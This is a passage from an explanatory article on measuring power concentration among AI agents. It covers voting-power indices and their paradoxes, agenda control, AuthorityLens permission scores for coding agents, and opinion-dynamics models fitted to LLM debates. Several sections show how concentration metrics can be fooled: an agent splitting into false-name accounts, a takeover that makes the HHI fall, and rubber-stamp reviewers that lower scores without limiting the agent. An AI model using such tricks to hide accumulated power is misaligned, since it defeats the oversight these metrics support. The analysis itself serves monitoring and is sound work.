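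Other tests of the indices give some support to both sides. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, an experiment, people traded votes in online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the measured power, but vote shares did not. However, the experiment was designed to remove outside political forces, including the shared swings that Gelman and colleagues blame for the indices' failure. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) used real decisions in LiquidFeedback, a voting platform run by Germany's Pirate Party, and compared each index's predictions with how often members were in a position to decide a vote. Three indices that dropped the assumption of equally likely votes had squared errors of 76.6, 227.8 and 232.0, so whatever replaces the assumption has to fit the group.

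### Agents that control the agenda

An agent can control a group's decisions without having a vote. Suppose a planning agent, F, decides which proposals reach the committee. F has no voting weight, so it never has a swing, and its Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are both zero. But if F has ten drafts, four of which the committee would pass, F can choose which of the four is adopted or ensure that none is.

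F's control can be complete when there are three options and the group votes on two at a time. Suppose three agents with equal votes have these preferences:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | X | Y | Z |
| H | Y | Z | X |
| I | Z | X | Y |

A majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. If F wants X to win, it first holds a vote between Y and Z. Y wins, then loses to X. If F wants Y or Z to win, it can start with a different pair. This works even if the agents anticipate the final vote and plan for it, although F then has to use a different order for each result. F picks the winner every time, even though the three voters have equal power by either index, with an HHI of 0.33.

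A partial remedy is to treat F's approval as part of the voting rule. On the committee of five, a proposal then passes only if F submits it and the yes votes reach 5. F now belongs to every winning coalition, and the Shapley–Shubik index becomes 0.5 for F, 0.3 for A and 0.05 for each of the others. This captures F's ability to keep a proposal from a vote, but not its ability to choose or write the proposal.

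To cover that as well, the analyst has to look at what an agent can bring about. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) measures an agent's influence by its menu, the set of outcomes it can produce by changing its stated preferences while all others stay fixed. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive agent's menu contains both results and any other agent's contains only one, so having a swing is a special case of having a larger menu. With the ten drafts, F's menu would have five outcomes: the four drafts that would pass, and no change. The paper's formal results apply only to procedures in which no agent can gain by misstating its preferences, a condition many agendas do not meet.

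Napel and Mika Widgrén developed a related approach that measures how sensitive the final decision is to a change in one agent's preferences. It accounts for the order of the steps and for strategic behaviour. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* presents such strategic measures as a natural generalisation of the Banzhaf measure. They require much more information than the standard indices, because the analyst must specify who can propose, who can amend and what each agent wants.

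The extra work may not always change the answer much. Napel and Widgrén compared the two kinds of measure for European Union legislation and found the standard indices to be a rather good first approximation. The standard indices are probably a worse approximation for a team of AI agents in which one planner writes every option and the others can only accept or reject it.

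## Where power indices mislead

An agent's power index can fall when the agent takes over another agent's vote. Suppose seven agents have weights of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a proposal needs 11 to pass. The largest agent takes over the vote of one of the small ones, so the weights become 7, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. It can still do everything it could before, but its normalised Banzhaf index, which is its share of all the agents' swings, falls from 0.478 to 0.472.

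Felsenthal and Machover named this the bloc paradox, and the simplest example they could find had 13 agents. The seven-agent example comes from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014).

Before the takeover, the agent with weight 6 has 33 swings, one for each of the 32 combinations of the others' votes in which the agent with weight 5 votes yes, and one more when that agent votes no and all the small agents vote yes. The agent with weight 5 has 31 swings and each small agent has one, so the total is 69 and the largest agent's share is 33/69, or about 47.8%. After the takeover, the largest agent has 17 swings, the next has 15 and the four remaining small agents have one each, so the largest agent's share is 17/36, or about 47.2%.

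The absolute Banzhaf measure, which is the fraction of the others' voting combinations in which an agent has a swing, shows what happened:

| Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 33/64 (0.516) | 34/64 (0.531) |
| Weight 5 | 31/64 (0.484) | 30/64 (0.469) |
| Each small agent | 1/64 (0.016) | 2/64 (0.031) |
| Sum over all agents | 69/64 | 72/64 |

The largest agent gained power, but its share fell because the small agents gained proportionally more. A small agent has a swing only when every other agent votes in one particular way, which is twice as likely with five other agents as with six.

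### A takeover that looks like dispersal

The effect on measured concentration is worse, because changing the power index does not remove it:

| Score | Largest agent's share, before and after | HHI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Voting weight | 0.375, 0.438 | 0.258, 0.305 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0.478, 0.472 | 0.432, 0.400 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.524, 0.533 | 0.405, 0.400 |

The Herfindahl index (HHI) of the weights rises, as it should when one agent absorbs another. But the HHI of the Banzhaf shares falls, and the effective number of agents rises from 2.3 to 2.5 even though there is one fewer agent. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the absorber more power after the takeover, but the HHI of those shares still falls slightly. The share of the agent with weight 5 drops from 0.357 to 0.333, which lowers the sum of squares by more than the absorber's gain raises it.

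The HHI meets Hannah and Kay's criterion that a merger should raise a concentration index, but the criterion assumes that the merged agent's share is the sum of the two old shares and that nobody else's share changes. Voting power does not add up this way. The two agents had a combined Banzhaf share of 0.493 before they merged, and the merged agent has 0.472. The largest agent's absolute Banzhaf measure and its Shapley–Shubik index both rise, so either would be better here for detecting a takeover.

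Aziz and colleagues also show that the paradox has limits. Absorbing one agent never lowers the absorber's Shapley–Shubik index. It can lower the absorber's normalised Banzhaf index, but by at most half, and not at all if the absorbed agent had at least as much weight as the absorber.

The normalised index can also rank two possible takeovers in the wrong order. With weights of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 9, an agent of weight 3 that absorbs the other agent of weight 3 has an index of 0.400. If it absorbs the agent of weight 2 instead, its index is 0.412. The absolute measure reverses the order, giving 0.500 for the first takeover and 0.438 for the second.

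### Giving votes away

In the donation paradox, an agent gains power by giving some of its weight to another. Suppose five agents have weights of 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the quota is 8. The largest agent has 9 of the 19 swings, a share of 0.474. If it gives one unit to the next largest, the weights become 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Nothing can now pass unless both large agents agree, so the small ones are powerless. The donor now has 8 of the 16 swings, and its share rises to 0.500.

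The donor's absolute Banzhaf measure falls from 9/16 to 8/16, and its Shapley–Shubik index falls from 0.55 to 0.50. Only its normalised Banzhaf index rises, because the small agents lose their three swings, which shrinks the total used to normalise the index. An analyst who used that index to track delegation among AI agents could conclude that an agent became more powerful by delegating.

Holler and Napel report in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures* that the normalised Banzhaf index suffers from both the bloc and the donation paradox, while the absolute Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index suffer from neither. These are the two paradoxes that Felsenthal and Machover count against an index, and they concluded that the normalised Banzhaf index is, at best, "seriously flawed".

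A bloc can have less voting power than its members had in total before they merged. This is not necessarily a flaw in the index, because the members can no longer vote separately, and votes beyond the number needed to win add little.

### Quarrels

Two agents may appear to gain power by refusing to work together. Suppose J has weight 2, K and L have weight 1 each, and the quota is 3, so J needs the support of either K or L. J has three swings and the others have one each, which gives K and L a normalised Banzhaf index of 0.20 each. If K and L then refuse ever to support the same proposal, the coalition of all three can no longer form. J loses a swing because it was the only member whose departure would have made that coalition lose. K and L keep their one swing each, so their indices rise to 0.25.

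The political scientist Steven Brams, who described this quarrelling paradox in 1975, thought it revealed a real incentive to quarrel. The political theorist Brian Barry called that conclusion "manifestly absurd". Felsenthal and Machover took the milder view that a relative index can reasonably rise after a quarrel, because the quarrel may hurt others more than it hurts the two agents involved. Abizadeh and Vetta endorse this view in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* (2022). In the example above, the quarrel hurt J but left K and L with exactly as many swings as before.

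That explanation does not apply to an absolute measure. Both the absolute Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index can fail the two earlier formal tests for quarrels, but Abizadeh and Vetta argue that the tests themselves are faulty. One reason is that in Felsenthal and Machover's version, the agents quarrel only when both vote yes, so they may still block proposals together by voting no. In Abizadeh and Vetta's version, two quarrelling agents who vote the same way, whether yes or no, achieve no more than one of them could with the other opposed.

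Under this definition, J can pass a proposal when both K and L vote no, because J could already pass it when only one of them did. K's and L's absolute measures therefore each drop from 0.25 to 0. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that neither index ever rises for an agent that enters a quarrel of this kind.

### New members

An agent can also gain power when another agent joins. Suppose three agents have weight 2, a fourth has weight 1, and proposals pass by simple majority. The total weight is 7, so the quota is 4. The fourth agent would have a swing only if the others' yes votes added up to exactly 3, but they always add up to an even number, so it has no power. If a fifth agent with weight 1 joins, the total rises to 8 and the quota to 5. The fourth agent then has a swing when exactly two of the weight-2 agents vote yes and the fifth agent votes no.

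Another agent with weight 1 then joins, so the total is 8 and a majority is 5. The fourth agent now has a swing whenever exactly two of the large agents vote yes and the newcomer votes no, which happens in 3 of the 16 combinations of the other four agents' votes. It had no power before and now has some, even though its share of the total weight has fallen from 1/7 to 1/8.

The absolute Banzhaf measure, its normalised version and the Shapley–Shubik index all rise from zero, and so would any index that gives power to exactly those agents that sometimes have a swing. Here the indices seem right and the intuition wrong, because the agent's vote can now decide something that it could not decide before. Holler and Napel cite Brams and his co-author Paul Affuso for the same view, that the mistake is to equate power with size. They add that in some groups the Shapley–Shubik index shows the paradox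 and the normalised Banzhaf index does not.

### Agents with a veto

A blocker is an agent that can veto any proposal, as a safety reviewer might. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) proposes five conditions that an index should meet in groups with blockers. The absolute Banzhaf measure fails four of them, and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two.

One of the conditions on blocs is that a bloc that includes a blocker should not have more power than its members had in total, presumably because the blocker could already stop everything alone. The absolute Banzhaf measure can violate this condition. In the committee of five, where A, B, C, D and E have weights of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, raising the quota from 5 to 9 makes every agent a blocker. Each then has a swing only when the other four all vote yes, so each has a measure of 1/16. If C, D and E merge,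 three agents remain, and each has a swing in 1 of 4 combinations. The bloc's measure is therefore 4/16, while its members had 3/16 in total.

The Shapley–Shubik index can do the same. J, K and L have indices of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and J is a blocker. If J and K merge, their bloc can pass anything and has an index of 1, more than their combined 5/6. This case is easier to accept because L has lost all its power and the indices always sum to 1, so L's 1/6 must go to the bloc.

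The other failure of the Shapley–Shubik index is that adding an agent with a veto can change the relative power of the existing agents. Suppose a reviewer, M, joins J, K and L and can veto their decisions. The veto applies equally to whatever the three decide, so it should not change how J's power compares with K's. But by the Shapley–Shubik index, J has four times K's power before M joins and five times as much afterwards (5/12 to 1/12). By the Banzhaf measure, J has three times K's power in both cases.

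Kaniovski and Kurz (2018), in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, report a similar trade-off. The Shapley–Shubik index avoids the bloc and donation paradoxes but fails when proposals also need a second chamber's approval. M is the smallest possible second chamber. The normalised Banzhaf index passes the two-chamber test but is subject to both paradoxes.

The table shows which indices can suffer from each paradox:

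| Paradox | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent loses power by absorbing another | No | Yes | No |
| An agent gains power by giving votes away | No | Yes | No |
| Two agents gain power by quarrelling, by the older definitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent gains power when a new agent joins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bloc with a blocker exceeds the sum of its members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
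| A new blocker changes the others' relative power | No | No | Yes |

### Are the paradoxes faults?

Holler and Napel think critics are too quick to disqualify an index over results like these. Power can behave oddly, and a measure that cannot show this is not much use. For example, if agents have positions on a scale, an agent in the middle may be pivotal more often than one at the edge with somewhat more weight.

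They apply the same defence to the Public Good Index, which counts only the minimal winning coalitions each agent belongs to. With weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, the agent of weight 20 belongs to two of the five minimal winning coalitions and has an index of 0.133, while each agent of weight 15 belongs to three and has an index of 0.200. Felsenthal and Machover call any index that can rank a heavier agent below a lighter one pathological.

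For a purely formal measure, Felsenthal and Machover seem to be right about this example. The agent of weight 20 can replace any lighter agent in any winning coalition, and nothing in the weights or the quota puts it at a disadvantage. If the agents' positions or alliances do, the analyst should add that information to the model rather than rely on an index that happens to score the agent below a lighter one.

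A practical test for the Banzhaf index is whether the agent's absolute measure moves in the same direction as its share. Both rise in the new-member example, but they move in opposite directions in the bloc and donation examples, where the agent's share changes because of changes in the other agents' measures.

### Posing as several agents

Aziz and colleagues studied the bloc paradox because of a related problem. If a system pays agents according to their power, an agent may be able to earn more by splitting its weight between two accounts. Whether this works depends on the quota. Suppose three agents have weight 2 each, so each has an index of 1/3, and one of them splits into two accounts of weight 1:

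| Quota | Normalised Banzhaf index of the two accounts | Shapley–Shubik index of the two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Splitting an agent into two accounts can lower its Shapley–Shubik index but raise its normalised Banzhaf index. Suppose the weights are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the quota is 5, and the largest agent splits into two accounts of weight 1. Its combined Shapley–Shubik index falls from 0.400 to 0.333, while its combined normalised Banzhaf index rises from 0.294 to 0.333.

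Aziz and colleagues prove limits on what an agent can gain or lose by splitting in two, where n is the number of agents before the split:

- Its Shapley–Shubik index can grow by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2, and can shrink to no less than 2/(n + 1) of its old value. Some groups reach each limit exactly.
- Its normalised Banzhaf index can at most double, and keeps at least 1/n of its old value. Some large groups come close to doubling, but it is not known whether any group reaches the lower limit.

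For a committee of five, a split can therefore multiply an agent's Shapley–Shubik index by at most 1.67 or cut it to a third.

Splitting an agent into several accounts can also greatly reduce its measured power under the Banzhaf index. Suppose an agent of weight 200 sits with 99 agents of weight 1, and the quota is 150. The large agent is a dictator with an index of 1. If it splits into two accounts of weight 100, the two together hold only about 20% of the swings, but their owner still dictates every decision as long as both accounts vote the same way. The index drops because it treats the accounts as independent voters.

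The limit of 2 does not apply to an agent that opens more than two accounts. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, show that when every agent has to agree, splitting always increases an agent's share of power. If one of n agents splits into k accounts, its share becomes k/(n + k − 1). On the committee with a quota of 9, an agent with ten accounts would have 10/14 (71%) of the power by either index, up from 20%, but it could still only block decisions, as before. Aziz and Paterson note that every other agent has the same reason to split, and if all of them split equally, their shares return to what they were.

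Deciding whether an agent can raise its index by splitting its weight is NP-hard for both indices, so in theory an agent may struggle to find such a split, but this gives little protection in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random groups of 5 to 24 agents and tried every way to divide one agent's weight into two whole numbers. At least one split raised the Shapley–Shubik index in over 95.5% of the experiments.

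### Crediting agents whose votes were not decisive

All the indices in the table credit an agent only when changing its vote alone would change the result. If three agents vote by majority rule and all vote yes, none has a swing, although together they passed the proposal. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) proposes a measure that gives partial credit in such cases.

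They score an agent in each possible division of the votes:

- The score is 1 if the agent's own vote decides the result.
- The score is 0 if the agent voted for the losing side.
- Otherwise, the analyst considers every division that has the same result but one agent fewer on the winning side, and averages the agent's scores in those divisions.

The last rule repeats until it reaches divisions where the agent is decisive or on the losing side. In the 3–0 vote, there are three ways to switch one yes vote to no. The agent scores 1 in the two where it still votes yes, because it is decisive there, and 0 in the one where it has switched, so its average score is 2/3. More generally, when all votes have equal weight and the winning side needed m votes, each of the k agents on that side scores m/k.

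The recursive measure is the agent's average score over all divisions, weighted by how likely each division is:

Recursive measure = sum over all divisions of (probability of the division × agent's score in it)

The measure also gives credit to Machover's five majority voters, who never split three to two and so never have a swing. Each voter scores 3/5 for a unanimous vote and 3/4 for being on the winning side of a four-to-one vote.

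For the committee of five with a quota of 5 and all divisions equally likely, the recursive measure is 0.925 for A and 0.306 for each of the others, compared with absolute Banzhaf measures of 0.875 and 0.125. The scores of B, C, D and E rise most under the recursive measure because these members often join a majority that would have won without them.

Abizadeh and Vetta prove that the recursive measure avoids the bloc and donation paradoxes, never rises for agents that enter a quarrel (as the paper defines it), and meets all five of their conditions on blockers. It also gives a heavier agent at least as much power as a lighter one, and is zero only for agents that never have a swing. They use these conditions to rule out measures, and do not claim that the conditions single out one correct measure. They favor the recursive measure because, they argue, it fits what people mean by exercising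 power.

That argument depends on a disputed view of causation. Some philosophers would say that a unanimous group causes the result together and that no individual does. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that a group can't plausibly cause something that none of its members contributed to.

The measure is also harder to compute than a count of swings. An agent has as many swings when voting yes as when voting no, so an analyst counting swings needs to look at only one side. Partial credit lacks this symmetry, so the analyst has to calculate the power to pass and the power to block separately. In Abizadeh and Vetta's example, with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 8, the agent of weight 4 scores 0.258 for passing and 0.294 for blocking, or 0.552 in total. Each score also depends on the scores in smaller divisions, so the direct calculation covers all 2ⁿ divisions. The fast methods for counting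 swings track only total weights, so they can't be applied directly.

An agent can get credit for a result without being able to change it. If five copies of a model always vote the same way, each scores 3/5 on the recursive measure, but an attacker who took over one copy could not change any result. The recursive measure is therefore useful for working out which agents share responsibility for a decision, while swings show what one compromised agent could do.

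Turning recursive scores into shares can also make a group look more equal than it is. The committee's shares would be 0.43 for A and 0.14 for each of the others, giving an HHI of 0.266. Although A decides most votes, this is lower than the HHI of the weights (0.284) and far lower than the HHI of the Banzhaf shares (0.438).

### What normalising hides

Dividing by the total removes any information about how much power there is to share. When the committee's quota is 9, all five agents have to agree. Each has a normalised Banzhaf index of 0.2, so the HHI is 0.2 and the effective number is 5, the values for a perfectly equal split. Each agent has a swing in only 1 of the 16 combinations of the others' votes. If the five had one vote each and decided by majority, the indices would be the same, but each agent would have a swing in 6 of the 16.

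Raising the quota from 5 to 9 more than doubles B's share, from 0.09 to 0.20, but halves its chance of having a swing, from 2/16 to 1/16. A's chance drops from 14/16 to 1/16, and no agent gains power in absolute terms. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, 31 of every 32 proposals now fail, so the change mainly protects the status quo.

A committee with the opposite rule would have the same figures. If the quota were 1, any agent could pass any proposal alone. Each agent would have a swing only when the other four all voted no, which is again 1 of the 16 combinations of their votes, and each share would be 0.2.

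Every voting rule has a dual, in which a set of agents can pass a proposal exactly when it could have blocked one under the original rule. Kaniovski and Kurz point out that a rule and its dual have the same Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices. The dual of the committee's quota of 9 is a quota of 1, which is why neither index can distinguish "all of them must agree" from "any one of them can act". For agents that can delete files or move money, that difference may be the most important fact about the system. Coleman's measures do show it, because they separate the power to initiate action from the power to prevent it.

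### Scoring who can bring about an outcome

AuthorityLens, which Chen and colleagues applied to coding agents, avoids this problem by leaving its scores (1 divided by the size of a participant's smallest minimal coalition, averaged over all outcomes) unnormalised. The table compares them with the power indices when two agents might bring about a single outcome:

| Who can bring about the outcome | Normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | AuthorityLens |
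|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Either agent alone | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 each |
| Only both together | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

If a second agent gains the ability to delete a file and the first keeps it, both score 1. If the second agent has to approve the deletion instead, both score 0.5. Chen and colleagues call the first case replication of authority and the second separation. In both cases, the other indices fall to 0.5 and the HHI of the shares falls from 1 to 0.5. A security team would want to know which had happened, because replication gives an attacker a second target, while separation gives the system a check.

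In real coding agents, adding another agent can leave the assistant's score unchanged or lower it. In OpenAI's Codex, when the user has to approve risky actions, the assistant can cause 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user. Its score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764, and the user's is 0.233. Copies that the assistant starts have the same permissions, so each copy also scores 0.764 and the original keeps its score. In OpenCode, another coding tool, even a helper agent meant for exploring code scores 0.896, as high as the main agent. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, adding an AI reviewer cuts the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450.

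The scores measure what participants could do, not how often they do it. If one agent can act alone and two others can act only as a pair, AuthorityLens gives them 1, 0.5 and 0.5, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives them 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues defend the pair's higher scores, arguing that the two agents can bring about the outcome together, even though the first agent does not need them.

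Two of the method's simplifications matter in practice. It weights all outcomes equally, so reading a harmless file counts as much as leaking a password. It also counts every reviewer as a separate participant, even one that is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people approve most of the permission requests they see. Adding a reviewer that approves everything halves the assistant's score but barely changes what the assistant can do.

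In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use similar coalitions to study whole institutions. They describe three ways people can lose control of collective decisions: fewer people take part, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, or AI systems choose which options reach the people who decide. To track this loss of control, they propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

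An HHI of voting power can miss this end state, because the coalition may have more than one member. Suppose three agents must agree on every decision and no other agent affects the outcome. Each has a third of the power by either index, so the HHI is 0.33. The HHI is also 0.33 if the three decide by majority, even though any two of them can then win. AuthorityLens scores would differ between the two cases, with each agent scoring 1/3 when all three must agree and 1/2 under majority rule.

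The number of coalitions also depends on what counts as one agent. In Codex's Full Access mode, the assistant and every copy it starts can each bring about all 599 outcomes alone. Each is therefore a minimal coalition if copies count as separate agents, but there is only one minimal coalition if they all count as one model.

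## Estimating influence from how agents respond to one another

Agents can change one another's minds before a vote, and power indices do not measure this. If every agent states its opinion after each round of discussion, an analyst can estimate how much each agent listens to the others and then work out whose starting opinion the group ends up with.

### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the simplest model of this process in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability that an answer is right. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and the others' opinions, and the weights never change.

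Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, use these weights:

| | Weight on P | Weight on Q | Weight on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

P starts at 0.9, and Q and R start at 0.3. After one round, P is at 0.78 and the other two are at 0.54. After three rounds, P is at 0.71 and the other two are at 0.67, and all three eventually settle at 0.70. The plain average of their starting opinions is 0.50.

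An agent's influence weight is the weight of its starting opinion in that final opinion. A round of averaging doesn't change where the group ends up, so the influence weights must give the same total before and after the round. This means that an agent's influence weight is the sum of the weights that all agents place on it, each multiplied by the influence weight of the agent that places it. If P's influence weight is p, Q and R share 1 − p, so:

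p = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p)

The solution is p = 2/3, and Q and R have 1/6 each. The HHI is 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36, or 0.5, and the effective number is 2.

This calculation does not use message counts. If R sends 90% of the messages and the others still give its opinion a weight of 0.1, the HHI of messages is above 0.8, but R's influence weight remains 1/6.

Part of P's influence comes from how little weight it gives the other agents. If P gave itself a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, its influence weight would fall from 0.67 to 0.40, even though Q and R would still give P the same weights as before.

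### When a large group gets the right answer

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied groups that average like this, assuming that each agent starts with the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. They proved that as the group grows, its final opinion approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. If one agent's weight stays fixed, its error still affects the final opinion, however large the group becomes.

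The HHI gives the same test, because it is at least the square of the largest share and at most the largest share. It therefore shrinks to zero exactly when the largest share does.

Adding agents does not always reduce the largest weight. When all links are mutual and every agent weights its neighbours equally, an agent's influence weight is its number of links divided by the total for all agents. Suppose a planner talks to every worker, each worker talks only to the planner, and each agent also counts its own opinion as one link. In a team of n agents, the planner has n of the 3n − 2 links. Its weight stays above one third however many workers join, and the team's effective number never reaches 9.

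Golub and Jackson also found that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to whether it is right, so quick consensus among agents is not evidence of accuracy.

The model assumes that agents make independent errors and that every agent starts with an opinion, but both assumptions often fail for AI agents. Copies of one AI model make correlated errors, which limit the effective team size even when influence is spread evenly. Some agents may also start with no opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that an informed agent's weight then also depends on how many uninformed agents are closer to it in the network than to any other informed agent. As a result, a network that would otherwise approach the truth may use only a fraction of the available information.

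### Adding stubbornness

In the DeGroot model, connected agents normally end up agreeing completely. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model, published in 1990, allows for lasting disagreement by adding a pull towards each agent's starting opinion:

New opinion = γ × starting opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' opinions]

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, and α is the weight on its own current opinion in the rest of the update. If γ is 0 for every agent, this is the DeGroot model. If the agents still disagree at the end, the analyst averages their final opinions and takes each agent's influence weight from that average.

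A little stubbornness can have a large effect in the long run. If Q has a γ of 0.01 and P and R have a γ of 0, all three eventually adopt Q's starting opinion, because nothing pulls P and R back to theirs. When every agent is slightly stubborn, long-run influence is roughly proportional to the DeGroot weight multiplied by γ. If all three have a γ of 0.01, P's weight is still about two thirds. If Q and R have a γ of 0.04 while P stays at 0.01, all three weights are about one third.

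These two cases are hard to tell apart from a short debate. From the same starting opinions, each agent's opinion after five rounds differs by no more than 0.03 between the two cases. In the long run, the group's average settles at about 0.70 in one case and 0.50 in the other. A model can therefore match five rounds of opinions closely and still get the long-run weights badly wrong. It is safer to calculate the weights for the rounds that took place. After five rounds, P's weight is 0.66 in one case and 0.62 in the other.

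### Fitting the model to debates

To fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a researcher asks each agent in every round for a probability distribution over the possible answers. A program then searches for the values of γ, α and the pairwise weights that best reproduce the recorded opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the model to ten-round debates this way. As a harder test, it also fitted the model to early rounds and predicted later ones. The predictions captured much of the later change in opinions, though the agents' behaviour was not perfectly stable over time.

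Bause and colleagues used the same set-up for their groups of five agents, which could all see one another's answers for five rounds. The agents answered 300 questions from MMLU-Pro (a test of academic knowledge), 300 from BBQ (a test of social bias) and 100 from CommonsenseQA. They ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or on Qwen2.5 with either 14 billion or 72 billion parameters. In some runs, the researchers gave agents different roles (such as doctor or careless student), areas of expertise or communication styles.

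The fitted opinions had a mean squared error of 0.00198, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a close fit, but the model is flexible, with 25 adjustable numbers for each question: every agent's γ and α, and three free weights on its peers. The typical error is also larger than the gap of 0.03 in the example above. The fit is good evidence that weighted averaging describes these debates, but weaker evidence for any particular set of long-run weights. The researchers left 4% of the fits out of their influence analysis because the weights were numerically unstable.

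The agents consistently reached consensus, and confidence was the best predictor of which few agents would dominate it. An agent's confidence is high when it puts most of its probability on one answer. Relative confidence, which is an agent's confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent, predicted influence better than confidence alone. A classifier using these and other measures, such as agreement with the group, identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Agents that were right more often also tended to have more influence, but this relationship was weaker.

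Within a group, the most stubborn agents had the most influence. This is partly because the formula multiplies an agent's long-run weight by its γ, so an agent with a γ of 0 has no long-run influence if any other agent is stubborn. Independently of the formula, the answers show that confident agents were less likely to switch to the majority's answer when they disagreed with it.

### Agents that drift without persuasion

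A fitted model can show influence where there is none. Suppose P, Q and R ignore one another, but their training pulls each of them halfway towards 0.7 in every round. P starts at 0.7 and stays there. Q goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.55, and R goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.6. The DeGroot model fits these numbers perfectly if Q and R each put half their weight on P. P then has an influence weight of 1 in the model, although no agent influenced any other.

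*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found a shared pull of this kind in networks of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents used models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Predictions of the average opinion had up to 88% less error when they included a fixed opinion towards which all agents drift. The fitted values imply that all 30 starting opinions together determine at most 12% of the long-run opinion, and the shared pull determines the rest.

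Probine and colleagues also fitted a separate weight for every pair of connected agents. An analyst needs these weights to find the influential agents, but fitting them barely improved predictions for new runs and in one case made them worse. The result may apply less to debates over exam questions, since training often gives models a settled view on topics such as vaccines. The shared pull may also include errors from the software that scored the agents' posts.

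*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to conversations between agents and found that their average susceptibility to peers was over 80%. But if the fit leaves out the shared pull, the effect of that pull can be counted as susceptibility. Running each agent alone for the same number of rounds would show how far it drifts without peers.

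A quick check can also rule out averaging models. A weighted average always stays within the range of the opinions that go into it, so neither model can explain a group whose opinions move outside the range of its starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that this happens in debates in some model families.

Researchers can test a fitting method by giving agents a known level of stubbornness and trying to recover it from what they write. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) did this and found that stubbornness could be recovered. It also found that each model distorts opinions in its own way when putting them into words. Llama, for example, shifted them all downwards. Opinions read from text may therefore need a separate correction for each model.

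### When concentrated influence helps

Bause and colleagues give a precise condition for a debate to beat a fixed average of its members. Let ψ be a fixed set of weights, such as equal ones, and let π be the weights that emerge in the debate on a given question. The debate beats the fixed weights if, on average over questions:

Sum of (ψᵢ − πᵢ) × rᵢ > D(ψ) − D(π)

Here rᵢ is agent i's expected squared error on the question, and D is the weighted spread of the agents' opinions around their weighted average. The left side is the gain from moving weight to better agents, and the right side is the benefit of averaging that the group loses.

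Suppose one confident agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other four give it 0.4. With equal weights, the group gives it 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. This is 0.04 lower than the agents' average squared error of 0.29, and the difference equals the variance of their probabilities. If the confident agent gets all the weight, the group's error falls to 0.01, because the weighted average of the agents' errors drops by 0.28 while the group loses only the 0.04 reduction that came from the variance.

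Now suppose the confident agent is wrong and gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1, while the others give it 0.6. Equal weights again produce an error of 0.25, but following the confident agent produces an error of 0.81. If a group faces a mixture of these two cases, following the confident agent reduces the average error only if that agent is right more than 70% of the time.

The HHI is 1 whenever the confident agent gets all the weight, whether that agent is right or wrong. A low HHI is therefore not a goal in itself, because a group that is protected from one agent's mistakes also can't rely on the one agent that knows the answer.

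Debate did not always improve accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than averaging the starting opinions, across all 12 combinations of model and prompting style. On CommonsenseQA, it was more accurate than averaging in only 5 of the 12. A single set of fixed weights, which the researchers tuned for accuracy over all the questions, did at least as well as debate in 11 of the 12 combinations on CommonsenseQA.

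### The averaging trap

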